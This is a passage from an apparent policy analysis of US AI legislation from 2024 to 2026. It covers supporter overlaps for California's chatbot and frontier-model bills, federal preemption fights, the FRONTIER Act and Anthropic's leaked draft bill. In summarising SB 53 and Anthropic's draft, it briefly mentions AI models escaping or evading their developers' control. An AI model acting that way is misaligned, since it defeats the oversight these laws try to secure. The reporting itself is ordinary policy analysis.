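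On 28 August 2026, three days before the final vote, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom again, this time to strongly support SB 1119. Ann O'Leary, a vice president for global policy, presented the bill as a continuation of the company's earlier work, including the ballot measure. She welcomed the bill's age checks, risk assessments, audits, parental controls and limits on advertising. Her list of "key provisions" does not mention families' right to sue.

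The letter also suggests what OpenAI wanted from the negotiations. O'Leary calls memory "integral" to the teen version of ChatGPT and praises lawmakers for preserving "responsible uses" of it. The July bill would have had companies delete conversations within 48 hours by default, but the final law lets them keep memory on for older teenagers under certain conditions. She also approves of the bill's recognition that "AI is not social media", a distinction that matters to OpenAI because it is trying to avoid rules written for addictive feeds.

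Forlini reports that O'Leary worked with the bill's three authors and that the talks sometimes became heated. OpenAI described its role as teaching policymakers how current models work. A spokesperson said Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon had been "equally involved", so OpenAI's influence is hard to separate from theirs.

The groups behind the March letter had objected to companies writing their own rules, and OpenAI still influenced the rules in this law. But legislators controlled the text, held public hearings on it and kept a right to sue that the company had not asked for. The legislature can also amend the law whenever enough members vote to do so.

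### Where the AB 1064 coalition split

The first split was over whether to work with OpenAI. Common Sense Media accepted the company as a partner, but Encode and Fairplay, both former allies in the AB 1064 campaign, considered the partnership unacceptable. The second split was over how much to demand before supporting a bill, especially on families' ability to sue and on emotional manipulation. Encode accepted less than the Children's Advocacy Institute did, even though it had taken the harder line against OpenAI.

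Neither disagreement divided ethics advocates from catastrophic-risk advocates. Child-safety groups were on both sides of each. EPIC, from the ethics camp, agreed with Encode about the ballot measure, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy agreed with Encode about the bill. This is only modest evidence that the two camps get along, because groups devoted mainly to catastrophic risk played no visible part in either dispute.

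The quarrel between Encode and Common Sense Media over OpenAI was short. Encode celebrated the suspension of Common Sense Media's ballot measure, but four months later, by 16 June, both organisations had registered support for SB 1119.

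## Which groups backed both child-safety and catastrophic-risk bills

In September 2025, before they fell out over OpenAI's ballot measure, Encode and Common Sense Media both supported AB 1064, on chatbots and children, and SB 53, on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models. Legislative staff updated the two bills' lists of supporters within a day of each other, so comparing the lists shows how many groups supported both bills at that time.

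### What SB 53 requires

Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed his stricter SB 1047 in 2024. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes three main sets of rules:

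- **Safety frameworks.** Large developers must publish and follow a document explaining how they test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, use outside assessors and protect their models from theft.
- **Incident reports.** Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, they must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.
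- **Whistleblower protection.** Developers may not punish employees responsible for assessing or managing these risks who report a serious danger or a breach of the law.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

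The suicides that prompted AB 1064 fall well outside this definition. Even if one chatbot contributed to a hundred suicides, each would normally count as a separate incident, and none would have to involve a weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Groups that backed both bills therefore supported action on two very different kinds of harm.

AB 1064 and SB 53 once used similar methods. According to *LEAD for Kids Act*, a Common Sense Media fact sheet, AB 1064 originally included risk assessments, audits and incident disclosure. By September only its chatbot rule remained. Amendments also weakened SB 53 by removing independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, two weeks before he vetoed AB 1064.

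### How far the lists overlap

The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 1064* (2025) has 23 supporters as of 8 September, and the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) has 48 as of 9 September. Six groups appear on both:

- Encode
- Common Sense Media
- the Children's Advocacy Institute
- the Center for AI and Digital Policy
- the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED)
- the Transparency Coalition

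The SB 53 total may be one too high, because "Safe AI Future" and "Secure Ai Future" could be the same group. Two later records change the result more. The Assembly committee's list of 11 September has 56 entries but only 54 organisations, because Encode appears under three names. It adds two AB 1064 supporters, the Center for Digital Democracy and InnovateEDU, and omits CITED. The omission was probably a mistake, because CITED was one of 23 groups that signed a letter supporting SB 53 on 24 September (Encode, 2025). The suicide-prevention group SAVE, another AB 1064 supporter, also signed.

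The table compares each record of SB 53's supporters with the same 23 supporters of AB 1064.

| Record of SB 53's supporters | Groups | Also backed AB 1064 | Share of AB 1064's 23 | Share of SB 53's supporters | Share of all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate list, 9 September | 48 | 6 | 26% | 12.5% | 9% of 65 |
| Assembly committee list, 11 September | 54 | 7 | 30% | 13% | 10% of 70 |
| Both lists and the letter | 64 | 9 | 39% | 14% | 12% of 78 |

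Between a quarter and two fifths of AB 1064's official supporters also backed SB 53. Most of SB 53's supporters had no recorded position on AB 1064.

The bills' opponents overlapped more than their supporters did. AB 1064 had six opponents and SB 53 had eight. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed both. They made up 27% of the 11 opponents, while 9% of the supporters on the same two lists backed both bills. Trade associations represent many kinds of company and lobby on a wide range of bills, so the higher figure isn't proof that the industry was more united. Anthropic, a TechNet member, supported SB 53 while TechNet opposed it.

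### Which groups crossed over

None of the six groups on both Senate lists works mainly on catastrophic risk. Common Sense Media and the Children's Advocacy Institute are child-safety groups, the Center for AI and Digital Policy is an ethics advocate, and Encode is a broker organisation. CITED, which works on technology's effects on democracy, and the Transparency Coalition, which works on openness about AI, are closer to the ethics camp.

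At least twelve groups that work mainly on catastrophic risk supported SB 53, the catastrophic-risk bill: the AI Futures Project, AI Lab Watch, Apart Research, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Center for AI Policy, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Existential Risk Observatory, the Future of Life Institute, Nonlinear, Redwood Research and the Secure AI Project. Child-safety groups and ethics advocates also supported it. None of the twelve is among the 23 official supporters of AB 1064, the child-safety bill.

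Chance could explain some of this, because the numbers are small. Excluding Encode, five of AB 1064's 22 supporters also backed SB 53, while none of the twelve catastrophic-risk groups backed AB 1064. If five double endorsements were distributed at random among these 34 groups, all five would fall among the 22 about one time in eleven. Including the later list and the letter brings the total to eight double endorsements and lowers the odds to about one in 57.

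The fuller count is somewhat unfair to the catastrophic-risk groups, because no equally complete record exists for AB 1064. Common Sense Media later claimed that nearly 70 organisations supported the bill, but it named only a few. The unnamed ones could include a catastrophic-risk group. In an earlier press release, Common Sense Media also named Tech Oversight California, which is missing from the official list. That group backed SB 53 too, so at least ten groups supported both bills.

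A group missing from a bill's list of supporters does not necessarily oppose the bill. Redwood Research does technical work on keeping dangerous AI systems under control and has no particular expertise in child psychology. Small research groups have little reason to spend staff time on a bill that paediatricians and parents already support. Specialisation probably explains most of the asymmetry, but child-safety groups are specialised too, and several of them still took a position on bioweapons and loss of control.

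In September 2025, catastrophic-risk groups did not add their names to the main bill on harms to children, which weighs against any suspicion that they were using those harms to win support for their own agenda. But they benefited from the popularity of child-safety groups, whose support for SB 53 made it look less like the project of a small movement worried about extinction.

SB 53 meets the test for an alliance between the camps because both registered support for it. Its supporters included ethics advocates such as the Center for AI and Digital Policy, Oakland Privacy and TechEquity Action, which works on the technology industry's effects on workers and housing, and catastrophic-risk groups such as the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research. This list is stronger evidence of unity than anything on AB 1064's list. But no single incident prompted SB 53, which grew out of the SB 1047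 veto and an expert report that Newsom commissioned afterwards.

### How the letter presented SB 53

Encode and Design It For Us, a youth coalition that campaigns for safer social media, sent the letter of 24 September with 21 other groups. Most of the signatories work on children's safety or represent young people. They argued that lawmakers had failed to foresee the harm social media would do and should not repeat the mistake with AI. They wrote that the Facebook whistleblowers Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar could have come forward years earlier if similar rules had been in place. StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California’s AI bill* also emphasized the comparison with social media.

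Much of the rest of the September letter closely follows an earlier support letter from the Secure AI Project and its allies, which the Senate Rules Committee reprinted. Both cover the same four recommendations from the governor's expert report, often in the same words. Both say that companies would report incidents to the attorney general, although under the final bill those reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. They differ mainly in how they describe the danger. The Secure AI Project wrote about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The September letter mentions catastrophic risk but none of these examples, and refers instead to a generation of young people.

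The comparison with social media works well for whistleblowers and company secrecy but less well for children's safety, because a developer could comply fully with SB 53 without ever studying how its chatbot affects a 14-year-old. Millions of young people already use the most advanced models, as the signatories noted, but SB 53 regulates the risk that those models will cause a catastrophe, so children would benefit mainly in the same way as everyone else.

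Supporters outside the letter gave other reasons. In the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Stuart Russell warns that AI could cause catastrophes in the near future and complains that AI companies face fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. Bruce Reed, head of AI at Common Sense Media, praises the same bill as "a triumph for transparency and trust" that would help America win the AI race. When Newsom signed it, the Future of Life Institute called the signing "a landmark moment for the AI safety movement" (Kleinman (2025), in *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*). They could all support a transparency law without agreeing on what they expected the companies to disclose.

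### What broker organisations do

Encode was the main organisation connecting the two camps, partly through its role as a bill sponsor. In California, a sponsor promotes a bill and usually helps to write it. Encode co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, and supported AB 1064 and SB 1119, the 2026 chatbot bill. No other organisation appears as a supporter of all four bills on the lists from 2024 to 2026.

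Encode took arguments written for a catastrophic-risk bill to groups that cared mainly about children, and the September letter presented those arguments in terms of the groups' own experience. Neither the child-safety groups nor the catastrophic-risk groups had to become experts in the other's subject.

Other organisations made narrower connections:

- The Center for AI and Digital Policy supported AB 1064, SB 53 and SB 1119. It is the clearest link from the ethics camp.
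- Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on incomes and corporate power, co-sponsored SB 53, and its parent organisation had co-sponsored SB 1047. Its involvement may help explain why unions supported these bills.
- The Midas Project, a watchdog that monitors AI companies' safety promises, signed the September letter alongside the child-safety groups.

Legislators can also connect ethics and catastrophic-risk advocates. Wiener voted for AB 1064 in committee, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, chaired the Assembly committee that reviewed SB 1047 and SB 53.

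A broker can make an alliance look broader than it is. If the Future of Life Institute works with Encode, and Encode works with Common Sense Media, the institute and Common Sense Media may still not work together. Without Encode, AB 1064's official list would include no group from the SB 1047 lists of 2024. The links depend on very few participants, as they do in research, where a few prolific authors connect the two fields. If one organisation's funding or priorities changed, several links could break at once.

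### SB 1047 in 2024

SB 1047 was much tougher than SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes a version covering models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Before training, developers would have had to write a safety plan and build in a way to shut the model down. From 2028 they would also have needed a certificate from an outside auditor. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and the penalty for a first violation could have reached 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour. Companies renting out large computing facilities would have had to identify their customers, much as ControlAI had proposed for deepfakes a few months earlier.

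The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) lists 41 supporters in April, and the Assembly committee's list has 39 in June. Most are AI safety groups, start-ups and investors. Only Encode, then called Encode Justice, also appears among AB 1064's 23 supporters the following year. The overlap on official lists grew from one group to six.

Part of that growth may come from timing, since both SB 1047 lists predate the final vote and some support arrived later. On 17 September 2024, ParentsTogether Action (2024), which says it represents more than 3 million families, urged Newsom to sign the bill. Its director, Ailen Arreaza, compared advanced AI with social media and gun violence, where parents were "always playing catch up". Child-safety groups made a similar argument for SB 53 a year later. At least one parents' organisation had therefore backed a catastrophic-risk bill before the chatbot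 lawsuits became a major issue in Sacramento.

SB 53 was also easier to support than SB 1047. It was milder and based on a report the governor had commissioned, so it carried less political risk for organisations new to the subject. The digital-rights and privacy groups Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy had offered to support SB 1047 only if lawmakers amended it. Oakland Privacy then backed SB 53 outright, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation is not on that bill's lists. The chatbot deaths probably also made child-safety groups more interested in AI, but the lists don't show how much of their support was due to the deaths and how much to the milder bill.

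### The same groups in 2026

In May 2026, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses counted five supporters of that year's chatbot bill, SB 1119. Three of them were among the six groups on both Senate lists in 2025, and two more of the six had joined by July. The sixth, the Children's Advocacy Institute, withheld its support because it wanted a stronger bill. Groups that work mainly on catastrophic risk again stayed off the lists, although they had seen from SB 53's success how useful child-safety organisations could be as allies.

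## The fight over overriding state AI laws

The US Constitution puts federal law above state law, so Congress could override SB 53 and California's chatbot laws, which is called preemption. Since 2025, the technology industry and the Trump administration have pressed Congress to preempt state AI laws, but most of the resulting proposals have spared laws that protect children. Child-safety groups could therefore keep the chatbot laws, while the catastrophic-risk groups that worked with them to pass SB 53 could lose that law.

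### How one bill could spare chatbot laws and block copies of SB 53

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 53. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. A savings clause would leave in place state rules that protect minors.

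SB 53 centers on published safety frameworks and incident reports, while California's chatbot laws mainly protect children. As introduced, the federal bill would leave the chatbot laws in place and prevent other states from copying SB 53. It is less clear whether SB 53 itself would survive, because the word "new" in the bill might protect laws already in force.

HB 286, a bill by the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, contained both kinds of rule. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it would have required large developers to publish a public safety plan and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Large developers running a chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach would also have had to publish a child protection plan. Section 9(b) would have blocked the safety plan and incident reporting requirements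 but not the child protection requirement.

The industry argues that companies cannot reasonably comply with fifty different sets of state rules. The trade association CCIA, which opposed both AB 1064 and SB 53, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends largely on the association's own assumptions about adoption.

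### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to a budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI, a phrase quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. The House text exempted general laws that did not single out AI, but it made no special allowance for children. Senate Republicans then tied the ban to billions of dollars in broadband funding so that it would meet the Senate's rules for budget bills.

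Because the moratorium threatened every kind of state AI law, groups with little else in common had the same reason to stop it. They mostly wrote separate letters. Common Sense Media (2025) and Encode AI (2025) announced two letters from child-safety and youth groups. Axios reported on another from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an alliance of civil rights organisations, in *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025). Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, described a letter it organised in *Senate AI Moratorium Worse than House Version*.

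| Date in 2025 | Signatories | Organisers | Camp or kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | 77 | Common Sense Media, Encode, Fairplay, Young People's Alliance | Child-safety and youth groups with a broker organisation |
| 12 June | More than 50 | Leadership Conference | Ethics advocates, including Color Of Change, the NAACP and Public Citizen |
| June | More than 140 | Demand Progress | Tech workers, unions and civil society groups |
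| 28 June | More than 140 | Encode, Common Sense Media, Fairplay, Young People's Alliance | Child-safety and youth groups with a broker organisation |

The letters gave different reasons for the same demand. The Leadership Conference wrote about biased policing, noting that six of the seven people known to have been misidentified by facial recognition were Black. It also defended Colorado's broad AI law. The coalition Encode helped lead wrote about scams against the elderly, deepfakes of artists, and recommendation systems that show users videos on eating disorders and self-harm. A few texts combined these concerns. The National Consumer Law Center's *Letter Opposing AI State Preemption* (2025) mentions both discrimination and the industry's "unpredictable safety risks" in one sentence.

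Some groups from different camps also worked on the same campaign. The Tech Oversight Project, an ethics advocate, backed the petition described in Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce*, as did Encode, the Center for Humane Technology and several parents' organisations. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* reports that Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) helped Common Sense Media, the Transparency Coalition and Mothers Against Media Addiction organise a letter from state lawmakers.

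No group that works mainly on catastrophic risk organised any of these letters, but that camp was involved through brokers and donors. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that ARI's money comes from "safety-focused" and "effective altruism-aligned" donor networks. ARI prefers state laws partly because it expects them to pass much faster than federal ones. This gives catastrophic-risk donors a practical reason to defend the states, but it is weaker evidence of an alliance than the camp's own organisations signing alongside the NAACP.

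Opponents of the moratorium drew one of their best-known arguments from the chatbot deaths. Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, wrote that the moratorium would give companies "free rein to create and launch products that sexually groom children", according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. The opposition also included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, so nobody can say how much the advocates' letters affected the outcome.

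### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, opposed the moratorium partly because it would weaken state laws on children's online safety. She also wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI copies of artists' voices. On the last weekend of June, Senator Ted Cruz offered her a version meant to address both concerns.

The compromise cut the moratorium to five years. It let states keep enforcing "generally applicable" laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. According to Reason, such laws could address AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden". Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) describes a second condition, which required them to "reasonably effectuate" the broader purposes of the law they belonged to.

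Those conditions made the exemption much narrower than it looked. The Institute for Law & AI, which studies legal questions about advanced AI, warned that the phrase "undue or disproportionate burden" would produce lawsuits and uncertainty without shielding the laws Blackburn cared about. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, disagreed. The Institute for Law & AI had the better argument on chatbots, because a company could have argued that a law written specifically for companion chatbots was not "generally applicable." California's legislature was considering such bills that summer.

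Common Sense Media, Encode, the Young People's Alliance and ARI wanted the provision removed even if it was amended. In a joint letter, signed first by Common Sense Media, they objected to a national rule "cobbled together under tight deadlines" and wrote that removing states' powers would leave families without protections they already relied on. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said the new version "does nothing to protect kids or consumers", according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*.

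Blackburn then abandoned the deal she had helped negotiate. She called it "not acceptable", CFO Dive reported, and said states had to remain free to act until Congress passed laws "like the Kids Online Safety Act" and an online privacy framework. Her statement, reproduced in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, left room for a later bargain by naming the federal laws she wanted first.

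At about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. The margin overstates how firmly senators opposed preemption. After the compromise collapsed, even Cruz backed removing the moratorium, and he acknowledged that many colleagues would rather not vote on the subject. He blamed "outside interests" for the failure of a deal that he thought had protected children.

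### The executive order of December 2025

Supporters of preemption then tried to add it to the annual defence bill. In November more than 250 organisations, including parents' groups, unions, artists and environmentalists, asked Congress to leave it out, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). State attorneys general also objected. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) quotes their concern about AI tools "engaging children in highly inappropriate ways". Republican leaders dropped the provision.

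President Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so the order pressures states instead. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it barred states with AI laws deemed "onerous" from receiving part of the federal broadband money. It also called for a draft law that Congress could pass to override state rules.

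The order lists child safety first among its exemptions, followed by data-centre infrastructure and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions* quotes the list. A draft that circulated in November lacked the child safety exemption, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation*. Adding it later suggests that the White House saw child safety as the objection it most needed to answer.

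Lawyers and advocates disagree about how much the order's child-safety exemption protects. The law firm ZwillGen writes that the order explicitly exempts child-safety protections from the federal effort. A commentary published by the education policy centre NEPC objects that the exemption appears only in Section 8, which covers recommendations to Congress. On this reading, the Justice Department may still sue over a state chatbot law, and the state may still lose broadband money. The Center for American Progress' *President Trump’s AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* likewise concludes that the order breaks the administration's promise to exempt child-safety laws. The critics' reading fits the order's structure better, though the administration wouldn't necessarily choose to sue over a law protecting children.

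A dispute in Utah soon gave critics a reason to distrust the White House. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's HB 286 and considered it "an unfixable bill". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it then died in the Senate. White House officials may have objected only to its rules on advanced models. If they wanted to spare its child-protection provisions, however, they could have asked Utah to pass those alone, and they ruled that out by calling the bill unfixable.

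The order gave ethics advocates little reassurance. ZwillGen expected it to target rules on bias testing and impact assessments, and the order describes state bans on algorithmic discrimination as forcing AI systems to alter "truthful outputs". The exemption for child safety therefore did not protect the other state laws that ethics advocates and catastrophic-risk advocates wanted to keep.

### The federal proposals of 2026

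In March the White House published a framework for legislation that would stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The tech trade group CCIA welcomed the framework. Its distinction between developing AI and using it would have suited child-safety groups reasonably well but catastrophic-risk groups very badly, since laws such as SB 53 regulate developers.

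By June the administration was negotiating a trade in which Congress would block state AI laws but also pass the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which concerns AI replicas of people's voices and likenesses, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). The offer closely matched what Blackburn had wanted a year earlier. Free-speech groups objected, so a deal designed to win over child-safety groups would have alienated many digital-rights groups.

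A few days before, Obernolte and Trahan had published a separate draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which combined federal rules for developers of advanced models with a three-year freeze on state AI laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the freeze could override all three existing state laws on such developers. In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers warned that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court" to strike down other state measures.

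More than 130 groups also wrote to oppose the draft. Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* lists among them the ethics advocates Public Citizen and UltraViolet Action, as well as the Young People's Alliance, which had also joined the 2025 letters. A safety group objected instead that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI opposed passing the draft as written but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

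The FRONTIER Act of July was close to that version. It limited preemption to the catastrophic-risk matters that the federal rules covered. States kept their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own procurement. Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to a statement from Trahan's office on the website Capitol Releases.

Broker organisations welcomed the revision without fully endorsing it. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called it "meaningfully better" than the June draft but said important issues remained. ARI responded with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). AVERI, a group that promotes independent audits of AI developers, praised the narrower preemption and the auditing rules but asked for improvements.

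These reactions make it less clear that the bill sacrifices the interests of catastrophic-risk advocates. It would override some of the state laws they support but impose federal duties that apply in every state, including the independent audits that California's legislature had cut from SB 53. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked the state laws without adding any federal duties in return. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators went further in September, with a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

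### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The company had backed SB 53 the year before, so safety advocates had expected more from it than from most of the industry.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the draft bill's terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. AI companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the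 results. The bill would also override some state laws.

The numbers resemble those in SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, which California uses to determine which dangers a developer must assess and write about. Anthropic's draft would instead make them the minimum the government must show before it can stop a model. The word "imminent" makes that harder to show, because a developer may know that a model could help with a biological weapon long before anybody can prove that an attack is about to happen.

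Safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic's spokesperson defended the proposals as "sensible policies". Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said that a few congressional offices had asked to see its published ideas in legislative form and that the draft omitted things Anthropic would ultimately like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a bill circulated in Congress is what its author is asking for, whatever else the author might prefer.

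That criticism is fair as an account of how lobbying works, because legislators learn from a safety-minded company's opening bid how little they need to demand. Anthropic conceded part of the argument about the states when it said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The quarrel was largely between catastrophic-risk advocates and a company they had regarded as an ally, so it is weak evidence about their relations with ethics advocates.

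### Where the FRONTIER Act stands

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). As of mid-September, none of the AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", which would set a federal minimum and leave more protective state laws in force. States could keep SB 53 or pass something stricter, and the difference in treatment between child-safety laws and catastrophic-risk laws would nearly disappear. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November.

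It is unclear whether Rep. Jay Obernolte will accept a floor. His office's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, promoted the July bill as "a uniform national standard" that would prevent a patchwork of state rules, and a floor would give up that uniformity. Trahan's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, calls the revision "her updated" bill. Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026), which improves the prospects for a floor.

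### Do the exemptions split the alliance?

The proposals have narrowed over time, which has helped some more than others. The table shows how each would have affected three kinds of state law.

| Proposal | Laws protecting children from AI | Laws on bias and other present harms | Laws on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Some spared | Mostly blocked | Blocked |
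| Executive order, December 2025 | Spared only in advice to Congress | Main target | Exposed |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | In doubt | In doubt | Blocked for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Spared | Mostly spared | New duties blocked in three areas |
| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 summary | Spared | Mostly spared | Stronger laws spared |

One possible reading of this history is that exemptions lead child-safety groups to drop their opposition, leaving catastrophic-risk groups to fight alone. The White House's actions support this reading, since officials added child safety to the executive order at a late stage and later offered online safety laws in return for preemption. Public Knowledge is not a child-safety group, but its change of position also fits. It opposed the June draft and backed the July bill once the remaining preemption covered only catastrophic risk.

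This reading assumes that advocates accepted a trade, but the organisers of the 2025 letters did not accept the exemption in the Blackburn–Cruz compromise. In another letter against a moratorium, Common Sense Media, Encode and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation refused in principle the trade that the White House offered. They welcomed federal action to protect children but insisted that it "must not come at the expense of states' constitutional authority".

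The other reading is that both camps reject partial deals because each depends on states to pass AI laws. Congress has passed the Take It Down Act but no comprehensive AI law, while California alone enacted two chatbot laws and SB 53 within a year. An exemption may also fail in court, and a group cannot be sure that today's wording will cover its future bills. This reading explains the events of 2025 well. It also explains why Public Citizen and UltraViolet Action opposed the Great American AI Act, even though its clearest targets were laws on advanced models. However, their letter described the draft as a ban on state AI regulation in general, so they may have been defending their own laws rather than SB 53.

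Shared need explains the alliance less well in 2026. Encode and the Institute for Law & AI were willing to consider some preemption if Congress offered strong enough federal rules, so part of the catastrophic-risk side was bargaining over its own state laws. Child-safety groups have not abandoned that side, but they have not had a very tempting offer either. The Blackburn–Cruz exemption was narrow and badly worded, and the FRONTIER Act would not require them to give up anything. In June the White House proposed passing the Kids Online Safety Act in exchange for overriding state AI laws. That trade would have tested the alliance better, but it has not become law.

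## The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026

While Congress argued over state laws, the Future of Life Institute tried to give critics of the AI companies a common programme. In January 2026 it brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans, and on 4 March it published the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Most earlier alliances had formed around a single bill or threat to state laws, but the declaration has 33 clauses on subjects ranging from children's attachment to chatbots to a ban on superintelligence. Some ethics advocates and some catastrophic-risk advocates signed it.

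### Two texts of 2025

Two earlier texts had each addressed some of the same issues. In May 2025, representatives of more than 50 organisations signed the National Declaration on AI and Kids' Safety, as Lucas (2025) reported in *Coalition Calls for Lawmakers, Tech Industry to Make AI Safer for Kids*. They set five conditions for AI products aimed at children. Companies would be barred from profiting from manipulative design that prolongs use, which the signatories said included humanlike companion chatbots. Companies would also have to collect only essential data, give parents oversight and controls, keep out harmful content, and undergo regular independent audits.

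The signatories Lucas names include Wes Hodges of the conservative think tank Heritage Foundation, Alix Fraser of the left-of-centre group Issue One, and a Republican state legislator who works to prevent teenage suicide. None of those he names represents a group that works mainly on catastrophic risk. The declaration's support from both left and right does not show that it also united ethics advocates with catastrophic-risk advocates.

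The second text, a statement the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025, concerned only superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists have found a safe way to proceed. Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, along with the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. Bannon and Beck gave the catastrophic-risk camp famous allies on the right, but the statement made no demands about children.

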